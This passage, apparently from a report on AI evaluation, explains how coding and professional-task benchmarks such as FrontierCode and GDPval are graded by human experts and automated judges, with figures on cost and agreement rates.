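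Such judgements take a lot of expert time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. Lu and colleagues say this reduced errors by 81% compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but their announcement describes the 81% as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions in one place and in all grading errors in another. They also work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

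Experts can also compare finished work directly, without a list of criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. This allows for solutions that the task's author never imagined, but it is slow, with each comparison taking over an hour on average. The main results used nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model across 220 tasks.

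Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is unreliable, although averaging many helps. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style. For example, Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's requests are precisely specified, whereas people at work often have to find out what a task involves. Performance fell when they gave models less context.

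An automated grader lowers the cost of grading. OpenAI's agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not much less often than the experts agreed with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three AI models judge work on GDPval tasks, and they agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. The models may share the same biases, so this agreement doesn't make them better judges than the experts.
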